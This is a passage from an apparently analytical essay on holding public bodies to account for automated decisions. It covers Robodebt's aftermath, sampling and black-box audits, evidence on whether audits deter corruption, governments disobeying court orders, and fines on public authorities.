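The scheme became much harder to defend once Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court. In September 2019, while Amato's case was under way, the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging and agreed to the court's declaration in Amato's favour. It ended the scheme in June 2020.

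The Federal Court's legal reasons were much the same as those Carney had given at the tribunal more than two and a half years earlier. But the court's declaration was public and had enough authority that the department could hardly go on collecting similar debts. The Solicitor-General's advice may have mattered just as much, because the government could not easily ignore the person giving it.

According to the Royal Commission, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It also wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, the government agreed to a settlement that The New Daily (2023) values at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation.

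In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation to settle a further class action, the Knox case. A year later Parliament passed a bill to facilitate those payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Robodebt had been justified by the money it would save, but it ended up costing a very large amount, which was paid by taxpayers and not by the officials who had kept the scheme going.

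### Findings on individuals

The Royal Commission put its recommendations about particular people in a sealed chapter. It referred six of them to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. The anti-corruption commission at first decided to take no action. After complaints, the inspector who oversees it found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025.

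Investigators questioned about 40 witnesses, mostly in private hearings over 35 days. In March 2026 they found that Withnell had acted corruptly by misleading Social Services in 2015, and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. They cleared the other four, including Catherine Halbert, who had helped edit the misleading explanation to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had found that she knew the explanation was false, but the investigators disagreed because she had taken over the work only a few weeks before Christmas 2016 and had to rely on incomplete records. They also accepted that Morrison had relied on his department's advice and had not realised that the Cabinet proposal was misleading.

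Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on the basis of this investigation, and neither could be dismissed because both had already retired. The law required witnesses to answer questions but barred prosecutors from using key admissions in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A reviewer may therefore have to choose between finding out what happened and punishing someone for it. Here the public probably gained more from the answers than from a prosecution, because prosecutors might never have obtained the admissions otherwise.

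Robodebt also depended on many people who were short of time, were unfamiliar with the law, or assumed that somebody else had checked. They did not act corruptly, and punishing two managers does little to prevent failures like theirs.

### A tribunal with more powers

The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 numbered recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). An unnumbered recommendation would have removed the freedom of information law's special protection for Cabinet documents. Public servants must now do their best to help the Ombudsman, and budget proposals must include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. By February 2026 the government had told the anti-corruption investigators that it had implemented both sets of changes.

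A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and it must publish decisions that involve significant points of law. The tribunal can force an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can take up an important case and issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council.

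Kyrou is confident that these powers together would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. Someone would have told the president about Carney's ruling, and the president could have sent the next similar case to the senior panel. That seems plausible, though Kyrou was describing the powers of a tribunal he was about to lead. He also acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. But it would have had to settle every suitable case, which is harder when the tribunal is looking for such cases.

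Before and during Robodebt, Social Services had also used a different method, which spread earnings from a payslip over more than one fortnight. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the department was recalculating the resulting debts. In October, the month the new tribunal opened, the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this serious enough to add a postscript to a report it had already written.

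Applying a ruling to other cases is still largely voluntary, because a tribunal decision about one person does not formally bind the department in the next case. But the department publicly announced its position within two months of the ruling, whereas during Robodebt, claimants had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had rejected the method behind their debts.

The Ombudsman's report shows that other agencies have similar weaknesses. Its staff used internal documents and 14 interviews to examine how four agencies learn from the tribunal's decisions. These agencies together accounted for about 96% of the cases people brought to the tribunal over 11 months. Only two, the workers' compensation body Comcare and the disability insurance agency, had an agency-wide plan for learning from those decisions. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, had no such plan, although it had a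 particularly strong reason to write one. Some agencies also left tribunal cases mainly to their lawyers, as Human Services had done. The Ombudsman recommended, but could not require, quarterly reports to senior managers on how often the tribunal overturns their agency's decisions.

### The plan for a law on automation

The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. It wanted agencies to tell people when they use automation, explain it in plain language and release the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It proposed a body that could audit these systems for unfairness, bias and technical faults.

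Progress has been slower on automated decisions than on the tribunal. In July 2026, three years after the report, the government listed a framework for them among its AI priorities (Carolino 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The Attorney-General is to lead the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments, a public register and an explanation for each person affected. Officials would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and agencies generally could not automate decisions that call for judgement. The Ombudsman would review and audit the systems. Independents' bills seldom become law without the government's support, but ministers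 could adopt or improve on its detailed proposals.

The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but that would add little by itself, because Robodebt was already unlawful and government lawyers had said so before it started. The audits could add more if the Ombudsman has enough technical staff to test a system directly instead of relying on the agency's account. An auditor who had recalculated a few dozen Robodebt cases from real payslips would have found the false debts without seeing any legal advice.

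## Finding errors through complaints, inspections and random samples

Outside reviewers mostly examined Robodebt because somebody had complained, which is known as complaint-driven oversight. In inspection-driven oversight, reviewers choose what to examine without waiting for a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the two methods "fire alarms" and "police patrols" in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, and argued that members of the US Congress have good reasons to prefer fire alarms.

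In police-patrol oversight, members of Congress read an agency's documents, commission studies, observe its work and hold hearings. This takes a lot of time, and the problems they find may not matter to any voter. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives people access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions, then waits for complaints. Citizens and interest groups do most of the monitoring at their own expense, and members can take credit for solving constituents' problems. According to *The Bureaucracy*, Magazinnik's lecture on the article, McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable to Congress.

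An agency that expects complaints has a reason to follow the law, even if nobody ends up complaining. But few people will complain about a loss that is smaller than the cost of complaining. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* points out that an agency can therefore make small departures from the law without provoking a challenge. If an appeal costs a claimant £90 in time and effort and has a 60% chance of success, it is worth making only if she has lost more than £150. A system that underpaid 20,000 people by £140 each would take £2.8 million from them, and none of them would have a financial reason to appeal.

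Magazinnik also covers a later criticism by the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures Congress sets and can turn them to their advantage. A public body often writes the letter that tells people about a decision and designs the form they must use to dispute it, so it partly controls how hard it is to complain.

### What complaints miss

If a system makes a million decisions a year and 2% are wrong, it makes 20,000 errors. If 5% of the people harmed appeal, there will be 1,000 appeals. If 60% of those succeed, the public body will correct 600 decisions, and the other 19,400 errors will stand. These figures are invented, but even if twice as many people appealed and all of them won, 18,000 errors would remain.

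Managers who looked only at appeals would find 600 mistakes in a million decisions, an error rate of 0.06%, and might think the system very accurate when the true rate was 33 times as high.

Legislators may not see this as a failure. McNollgast notes that scattered groups that take no part in an agency's proceedings are also less likely to influence elections. McCubbins and Schwartz set out to explain why politicians prefer "fire alarms", or oversight prompted by complaints, which can suit politicians well while leaving most errors uncorrected.

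Some errors produce no complaints. People rarely object when a system pays them too much, and they can hardly object to unfair selection if they do not know how the body selected them. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a member of Parliament, asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates.

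Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify benefit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a claimant cannot tell from a review letter whether the model picks people like her more often than others.

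### How many cases to check

A reviewer who checks randomly chosen decisions does not depend on complaints. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − e, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − e)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the reviewer must bring that last figure down to 0.05, which requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e),

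rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 2%, the reviewer needs 149 cases, and for 1%, 299. The size of the system hardly matters, so 149 cases are enough whether it makes a hundred thousand decisions a year or ten million. If each check took three hours, one person could finish 149 in about 12 weeks.

One error shows only that errors exist, and estimating how common they are takes a larger sample. If a reviewer checked 1,000 decisions and found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%, or 10,000 to 30,000 wrong decisions in a million. This range is wide but much more informative than a count of successful appeals.

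A random sample corrects very few errors by itself. If 2% of decisions are wrong, checking 149 cases would correct about three. Sampling is useful mainly because it can reveal what causes the errors. Software that misapplies a rule tends to do so in every similar case, so a programmer who understands one error can often search the records for the rest. This is harder with human officials, whose mistakes are more varied.

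The formula assumes that the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision. A reviewer who reread the travel records in HMRC's Child Benefit search would have found nothing wrong with many of the suspensions, because the records themselves were wrong. The reviewer would have needed other evidence, such as payroll data or proof of address from the family.

A sample with no errors is also weak evidence about a small group. Suppose 1% of claimants live near a land border, and the system gets half of their cases wrong and everyone else's right. The overall error rate is 0.5%, so a reviewer who checked 149 cases from the whole population would miss the problem 47% of the time. The table shows how many cases the reviewer would need to check in this and other situations.

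| Situation | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 2% of all decisions are wrong | 149 |
| 2% are wrong, but the reviewer notices only half of the errors | 299 |
| Half of the border cases are wrong, and the reviewer samples everyone | 598 |
| Half of the border cases are wrong, and the reviewer samples only those | 5 |
| 2% are wrong in each of ten regions, with a 95% chance in each region | 1,490 |
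| 2% are wrong in each of ten regions, with a 95% chance of finding errors in all ten | 2,620 |

Sampling by group can therefore take very little work or quite a lot, depending on whether the reviewer already suspects a particular group. Complaints can suggest which group to check. A few objections from Northern Ireland would have been a good reason to take a separate sample there, since a sample of 149 from all of HMRC's enquiries would have included only about five Northern Irish families.

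### Testing a live system from outside

Random sampling requires access to the body's files. Outsiders without access can sometimes send test cases through a system and compare the results, which researchers call a black-box audit. *Data Patching* (2026) traces the method to civil rights studies of housing and employment, in which similar applicants of different races might apply for the same home or job. Software auditors can use scripts, simulated accounts or prepared data instead of people posing as applicants.

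To test a fraud model, for example, an auditor could prepare 500 pairs of claims that differ only in whether the claimant is a single parent. Suppose the model treats both claims alike in 460 pairs, flags only the single parent in 30 and flags only the other claimant in 10. If being a single parent made no difference, the 40 pairs treated differently should split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 tests.

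Benefit systems are harder to test this way than websites. Someone who files a claim for an invented person may be committing fraud, and an invented person has no tax or travel records for the software to match. An auditor will usually need a test copy of the system and good evidence that it works like the live one. *Data Patching* also warns that findings may no longer apply after an update. An auditor with a test copy can rerun the same cases after each update at little extra cost.

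Researchers can also collect records of real decisions. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, explains how people in Britain and the EU can use data protection law to obtain their records from an organisation, and can then share them with researchers. People can request their records from public bodies too. But volunteers are not a random sample, and those who think a system has wronged them have more reason to take part, so their records are better evidence of how a system works than of how often it fails.

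Outside audits have found problems that no single case would have revealed. In 2016 journalists examined COMPAS, American software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that it overestimated the risk for Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, disputed the claim of bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes that dispute and cites outside audits of Dutch welfare fraud models that could unjustly trigger an investigation because of a person's immigration status, single parenthood or personal debt.

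*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that comparatively few public systems in use have been independently evaluated, and that earlier research on Germany's employment service tested models the service had not deployed. The study uses five years of real decisions from a working public employment system to compare demographic groups at each stage of recruitment. Following people through every stage matters because small gaps can add up. If one group passes each of three stages at 90% of the rate of another, its overall success rate will be about 73% of the other group's.

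Getting the records can take a lawsuit. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sued the government for information about an AI-driven programme that requires approval before Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In October *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reported further problems exposed by newly obtained records. An auditor with a legal right to the files could have started work seven months earlier.

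### Whether inspection changes conduct

Finding errors does little good unless public bodies then change their conduct. The most rigorous evidence on whether inspection makes them do so comes from studies of corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 per village. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, every village in the study learned before construction began that it was certain to be audited and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

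To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors then checked local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but even in audited villages almost 20% was missing. The auditors' findings were mostly procedural and seldom proved theft. Project officials' relatives also got more of the jobs in audited villages, which suggests that some officials replaced one kind of corruption with another.

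Olken also tested something close to a fire alarm. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money. Others received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and statistically insignificant. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to watch those payments. They had no effect on losses on materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which stopped village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

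Like the workers, a person who loses a benefit has a strong reason to get her own money back. But as with the missing gravel, everyone would gain if somebody had the faulty data match that caused the loss corrected, and each person has little reason to do the work.

Brazil tried inspection on a much larger scale. From 2003 the federal audit agency chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how the municipality had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities picked for the first time with those picked before. Because the lottery determined the groups at random, a difference in corruption between them was probably due to the earlier audit.

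In Brazil, corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities that had been audited before. This relative reduction is less than a third as large as the one in Indonesia, where missing spending fell from roughly 28% to 20%. The Indonesian villages knew they would be audited, while Brazilian mayors could only guess from experience how likely another audit was. In municipalities with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors heard about it.

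An audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal action explains 72% of the fall in corruption. They found no fall in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food and medical equipment. This is less encouraging for automated systems, because a badly designed data match is usually closer to mismanagement than to theft, and few officials expect to be prosecuted for one.

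In 2009 the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. But the higher risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services, or on whether families who received a cash benefit were entitled to it.

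Zamboni and Litschig explain each of these failures differently. Health workers risked losing their jobs at most, and auditors could not easily prove that a clinic had been closed when it should have been open. In the benefit programme, most people were already following the rules, so inspection had little to improve. The auditors there were looking for families who received too much, so the result provides little evidence about whether inspection would help families whom officials had wrongly refused.

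Results from other countries are also mixed. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study in Ghana in which the threat of an audit did not improve the distribution of bed nets, which already mostly followed the rules. In Puerto Rico, officials could foresee the audits. Audits held just before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run, but the difference had disappeared by later audits. Random timing might have made the improvement last longer. The Brazilian results also suggest that random checks will achieve less if nobody faces consequences for the errors found.

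### Learning to pass the test

Public bodies may respond to inspections by getting better at passing them. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found a clear example in Chile, a country with relatively little corruption. The national audit agency checked whether public bodies had followed purchasing rules. The government wanted them to hold more auctions, which any qualified firm can enter, and sign fewer direct contracts with suppliers they chose themselves.

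Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above and just below the cut-offs the agency used to decide whom to audit. After an audit, bodies held fewer auctions and signed more direct contracts. They justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. More of the work went to firms that had sold to the same body before, and prices seem to have risen.

The likely cause was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 potential checks specific to auctions and between four and seven for direct contracts. If an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, 53 checks will find at least one mistake 66% of the time, and five checks only 10%. In practice the gap in checks was smaller, but auctions still underwent more than twice as many as comparable direct contracts and led to twice as many recorded infractions. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of purchasing officers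 surveyed thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income.

Audits of automated systems could have a similar effect. If auditors ask 50 questions about a machine-learning model and five about a spreadsheet, a manager has a reason to put the risk score in a spreadsheet, even if the model is more accurate. Gerardino and colleagues suggest changing the checklists, or adjusting the audit risk and penalties for each procedure, so that officials do not face more trouble for choosing the better procedure.

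A reviewer can also check whether decisions were right, rather than whether staff completed each step. If the reviewer picks cases at random after the body has decided them, and compares them with evidence from outside the file, the body's easiest way to pass is to make fewer wrong decisions. The sample should include both approvals and refusals, and both people the system flagged and people it didn't. If auditors counted only wrongful suspensions, a department could get a perfect score by suspending nobody, however much fraud it missed.

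Public bodies do not always learn to evade inspection. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that Brazilian mayors had simply become better at hiding corruption after an audit. The Brazilian agency also chose at random which projects to inspect within each municipality, so a mayor could not rely on tidying up only some of the files.

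## What happens when a public body disobeys

An inspector can find a system's errors, but usually only a court can order a public body to correct them. The body disobeys only if it fails to do what an order requires of it, which is different from ignoring what judges have said about the law. Australia's Department of Human Services lost hundreds of tribunal cases over Robodebt and kept averaging other people's incomes, but it did not disobey the tribunal, because each ruling bound it in only one claimant's case. American lawyers call this practice nonacquiescence. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) says that several US agencies practise it regularly and that it has a substantial claim to be legitimate.

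### What stands behind an order

Suppose a court finds that a department's software has unlawfully stopped disability payments. The judge may simply declare that the department broke the law. A declaration doesn't order the department to do anything, but the department will usually end the unlawful practice anyway, as the Australian government did after Deanna Amato's case. An injunction is stronger because it orders the department to act, for example by restarting the payments within 14 days. If the department misses the deadline, the judge will often tighten the order first, by demanding weekly progress reports or appointing an expert to monitor the work.

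The last step is contempt, a court's finding that a party disobeyed its order. If a private company is in contempt, a judge can fine it a growing sum each day or jail its director until it obeys. These sanctions are awkward to use against a government. Taxes pay the fine, and in the US the marshals who would jail a federal official belong to the Justice Department, which also defends the official in court.

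English courts established only in 1993 that they could find a minister in contempt of court. Two years earlier the Home Office had deported an asylum seeker to Zaire. A judge ordered his return, but the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, cancelled the arrangements after receiving advice that the judge had no power to make the order. In *M v Home Office*, the House of Lords found the office of Home Secretary in contempt, rather than Baker personally, and imposed no punishment apart from legal costs. Lord Woolf thought the finding itself would vindicate the law and that Parliament should decide the consequences.

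### Contempt findings without sanctions

In *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders* (2019), Yale law professor Parrillo investigated whether American judges can do more than that. Appeal rulings contain little about this, so Parrillo's team searched one legal database for judges' opinions and another for dockets, the lists of everything filed in a case. They found about 80 suits in which a judge had held a federal agency in contempt, and another 150 opinions that discussed the subject. The paper also draws on about 1,400 dockets, from roughly 1990 to 2015, in which contempt came up but the judge made no such finding. Judges therefore seem to hold agencies in contempt in roughly one in 20 of these disputes, though the two databases differ too much for an exact rate.

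Several judges also tried to fine agencies or jail officials. Higher courts blocked nearly all of these sanctions, sometimes at the last moment, and allowed only a few minor ones. But they avoided ruling that such sanctions were unlawful. Parrillo thinks a court could probably take a fine out of an agency's budget, so an agency can't be sure of escaping a future fine.

Parrillo argues that shame gives contempt most of its power. A contempt finding damages the reputations of the agency, its leaders and its lawyers, and they have historically worked hard to avoid one. According to a 1985 report on the Environmental Protection Agency, top managers took the possibility of contempt "quite seriously and personally", although they faced no real danger of punishment.

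It is plausible that shame makes agencies obey, but this is difficult to test. If shame works well, an agency obeys and nobody asks for a contempt finding. The record would look the same if the agency obeyed because it agreed with the ruling or feared Congress.

Most disputes over compliance turn into negotiations. The agency says it needs more time, staff or data, and the judge can seldom check whether this is true, because American courts rarely let claimants demand an agency's internal documents in such cases. In one suit, Judge Jack Weinstein ordered the health department to send Medicare patients clearer letters when it refused them benefits. Getting those letters took six years of revised orders, and Weinstein concluded that there had been "stonewalling". A department that has to repair old software could make an even more convincing case for delay, since few judges know how long such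 a repair should take.

A judge who doubts the agency's account can order a senior official to come and explain it. Parrillo calls this a quasi-sanction, because it forces the agency to attend to the matter even if the judge learns little from the testimony.

### Disobedience since January 2025

The second Trump administration has severely tested Parrillo's argument. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reports on an Associated Press review of court records from the administration's first 15 months. The review found that district judges had ruled the administration in violation of an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full four-year terms of other recent presidents.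 The government eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases.

Some of the violations looked a little like compliance. A judge had barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for disaster funding. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overruled the judge. The judge called this "ham-handed". Deacon and Litman (2026) warn in *Legalistic Noncompliance* that courts may come to accept such conduct as compliance even when the government is doing little or nothing to carry out a ruling. Software would make this tactic easier. A department that had to stop using a risk score could retrain the model slightly, rename it and say that the order covered only the old model.

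The online law journal Just Security keeps a similar count. By March 2026, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025) listed 34 cases in which judges had raised concerns about noncompliance and 90 in which they had distrusted the government's information. The second number may matter more for automated systems, because a judge usually depends on the department's own account of what its software does.

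These totals leave out most of the recent habeas cases, in which a detained immigrant asks a judge to order their release. By June 2026, Just Security had found at least 740 of these cases in which orders were violated. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare in December, gave a much higher total. Lawfare had listed only 300 cases in April.

Better searching probably explains some of that increase. Lawfare used AI to search dockets across the country, and a person then checked every case (Pompilio, *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). The tracker counts cases, many of which involve several violations, and includes some trivial ones. Lawfare also notes that courts have no standard label for a violated order and that some judges simply give the government more time. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 1,444 without knowing how many orders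 the government obeyed.

The White House disputes that it has defied the courts. Its spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, told the Associated Press that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Government lawyers have mostly argued in court that the orders at issue did not cover what officials did.

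The record partly supports this reply. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the disputed policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. But an order binds the government until a court lifts it, so a later win on appeal does not excuse earlier disobedience. A government that obeys only the rulings it considers lawful is also judging its own case. And if officials expect to win about half of these appeals, they have less reason to obey in the meantime.

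Political bias among judges does not explain the findings well either. Presidents of both parties had appointed the judges who found violations, although 22 of the 29 were Democratic appointees. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, September 2026) reported a contempt finding by a judge Trump had appointed.

### Whether shame still works

Events in Minnesota give mixed evidence on whether shame makes public bodies obey. In January 2026 the chief federal judge there, Patrick Schiltz, learned that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still holding a man a court had ordered it to release. Schiltz summoned the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, to explain in person why he should not be held in contempt. Just Security's *Confrontation in Court* (2026) reports that the government released the man within hours, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing.

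Schiltz then published a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases that month. The publicity does not seem to have made violations rare. In February, Above the Law's *How Appealing Weekly Roundup* (2026) carried a New York Times headline about 210 violated orders in 143 Minnesota cases. Some of the additional violations may have been older ones missing from the first list, which judges had compiled in a hurry. Even so, the summons clearly worked faster than the list.

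A similar summons worked in California, where a judge wanted to question the acting head of the government's personnel office about mass dismissals. The government withdrew his sworn statement instead of letting him testify, and the judge ruled against the government. *Confrontation in Court* concedes that two cases are few and that convenience may explain both. A summons can also be easy to escape. ICE had to release only one man to avoid it, and a department can similarly settle with one claimant and keep its system.

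In *'Furious' judges are tired of assuming Trump administration's good faith* (Hutzler), the retired judge Jeremy Fogel gives a reason why shame might fail. He thinks "no one's going to get in trouble" inside the administration for skirting an order. People feel shame in front of those whose opinion they value, so an official whose superiors admire defiance may even gain from a contempt finding. Parrillo's argument is therefore probably still sound for a career manager in a routine dispute over benefit letters, and much weaker for a policy the president cares about.

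Few of these cases concern software, and none of the 34 headings in Just Security's list mentions an automated decision system. The closest cases involve the administration of benefits, including two over food assistance in November 2025. Judges found that the agriculture department had undermined their orders, and one said its letter about the payments was crafted "to feign compliance".

An order about a planned database shows how judges are adapting. Voting rights groups feared that states would use federal citizenship lists to remove eligible voters from their rolls. In September 2026 Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to give 30 days' notice before activating the portal that would publish the lists ahead of the midterm elections. A court can do little about a list once thousands of officials have downloaded it, so advance notice may be more useful than the threat of contempt afterwards.

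### Fines in Europe

European data protection regulators can fine organisations that misuse personal data, including in automated systems. Article 83(7) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each member state decide "whether and to what extent" its regulator may fine public bodies, and national rules differ widely.

| Country | Highest GDPR fine for a public authority |
|---|---|
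| Netherlands | €20 million |
| Ireland | €1 million, unless the authority competes with private firms |
| Sweden | 10 million kronor, about €900,000 |
| Germany and Austria | No fine in most cases |

Under the GDPR, companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 83(7) does not affect a regulator's other powers, so a German regulator that cannot fine a ministry can still order it to change a system.

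The EU's AI Act gives member states similar freedom. Article 99(8) requires each of them to lay down rules on how far its public bodies may be fined. A company that uses a prohibited AI system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, while a government can set a much lower limit for its own departments. The Act itself caps fines on the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million.

British law allows large fines on public bodies, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, chooses to impose small ones. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial of fewer and smaller fines and more public reprimands. He argued that fining a public body does not hurt shareholders or directors, as fining a company would, and can hurt the victims again by taking money from the services they use.

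The discounts have been large. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the surnames and roles of all its officers and staff, some of whom were at risk from paramilitaries. The ICO fined it £750,000 and said the fine would otherwise have been £5.6 million. The Ministry of Defence paid £350,000 instead of £700,000 for exposing the email addresses of Afghans trying to escape the Taliban.

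The ICO reviewed the trial and decided in December 2024 to keep the policy. Public bodies had told the ICO that published reprimands deterred them, mainly because of the damage to their reputations. This agrees with Parrillo's argument about shame, but organisations that would otherwise face fines have a reason to praise reprimands. The ICO's reprimand of the Home Office over its Helios watchlist shows the weakness of the policy, because it came two years after staff lost the ability to correct wrong records.

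The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has been more willing to fine the state. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for keeping records of Dutch parents' second nationalities and for using applicants' nationality in a model that automatically marked some childcare benefit applications as risky. In April 2022 it fined the tax administration another €3.7 million for keeping a secret list of suspected fraudsters. More than 270,000 people were on the list, many of them without good reason. Some could not get a payment plan for their debts because they were on it.

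These were large fines by the regulator's standards, but the second came to only about €14 for each person on the list. The regulator imposed it more than two years after the tax administration stopped using the list, so it could not have ended the harm. Other agencies may have taken it as a warning, but the childcare scandal, which had already brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, was a much stronger one.

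### Who pays the fine

When a regulator fines a company, the owners lose money and may replace the managers. A fine on a ministry usually goes back to the treasury that funds the ministry. If the treasury makes up the loss, the fine costs the government nothing. If it doesn't, the ministry has less to spend on its work, which hurts the people who depend on it. In either case, the managers responsible lose nothing directly.

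In an earlier article, *Making Government Pay* (2000), Levinson argued that governments respond to political costs, and that financial costs matter only if they become political. If so, a small fine that makes the front page may deter more than a large one that nobody notices. Levinson's argument also weakens the simple comparison of penalties and compliance costs with which Konisky and Teodoro began.

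When a court makes a public body pay a penalty, it can direct the money to a useful purpose. France's highest administrative court ordered the government in 2017 to reduce illegal air pollution. When the government did too little, the court made it pay €40 million in instalments between 2021 and 2023. Most of the first €10 million went to public agencies that work on air quality. In 2025 the court found that the government had complied. Cleaner cars would have improved the air somewhat anyway, so the payments account for only part of the improvement.

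A fine against a government is easier to collect when an outside body controls some of the government's money. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland, eventually more than €500 million. Poland abolished the body in 2022, but the court considered its changes insufficient and in 2023 halved the daily fine instead of ending it. Even this much pressure produced only partial compliance, and no national regulator has comparable power over its own finance ministry.

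### Suspending the system

A regulator can also order a public body to stop using data in a particular way. The Dutch tax administration used to build sole traders' VAT numbers from their citizen service numbers, which the law treats as confidential. Traders had to print the VAT number on their invoices, which exposed them to identity fraud. In December 2018 the regulator banned the practice from 1 January 2020. The tax administration gave the traders new numbers in time, although it kept the old ones for its own correspondence with them. A fine alone might not have brought about this change. It probably helped that the tax administration had a year's notice and that the solution was fairly simple.

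Suspension also changes a department's incentives more than most fines do. If a data match saves £60 million a year, the department loses £5 million each month it is switched off, more than six times the Northern Irish police fine. But suspension puts less pressure on a department when the system saves little, and the department may tell the court that claimants will suffer if the software stops, which is sometimes true, especially when the same software pays them.

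### Compensating the victims

Compensation comes from taxes too, but it goes to the people the system harmed. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. At that rate, the €2.75 million fine would have compensated about 92 parents. The scheme covers tens of thousands and has cost billions of euros. It has been slow because officials had to work out what had happened to each family.

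Whether compensation makes public bodies more careful depends on its size and on who has to pay it. HMRC's few payments to wronged Child Benefit claimants averaged £63. Paying that to all of the roughly 14,400 entitled families included in its search would have cost about £900,000, or 1.5% of the £60 million that HMRC estimated the first rollout saved. At £500 each, the bill would have been £7.2 million, or 12%. A department that had to pay this automatically, from its own budget, would have had a clear reason to keep the payroll check. Most of that incentive disappears if families have to ask for the money, because few will.

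### Naming and charging officials

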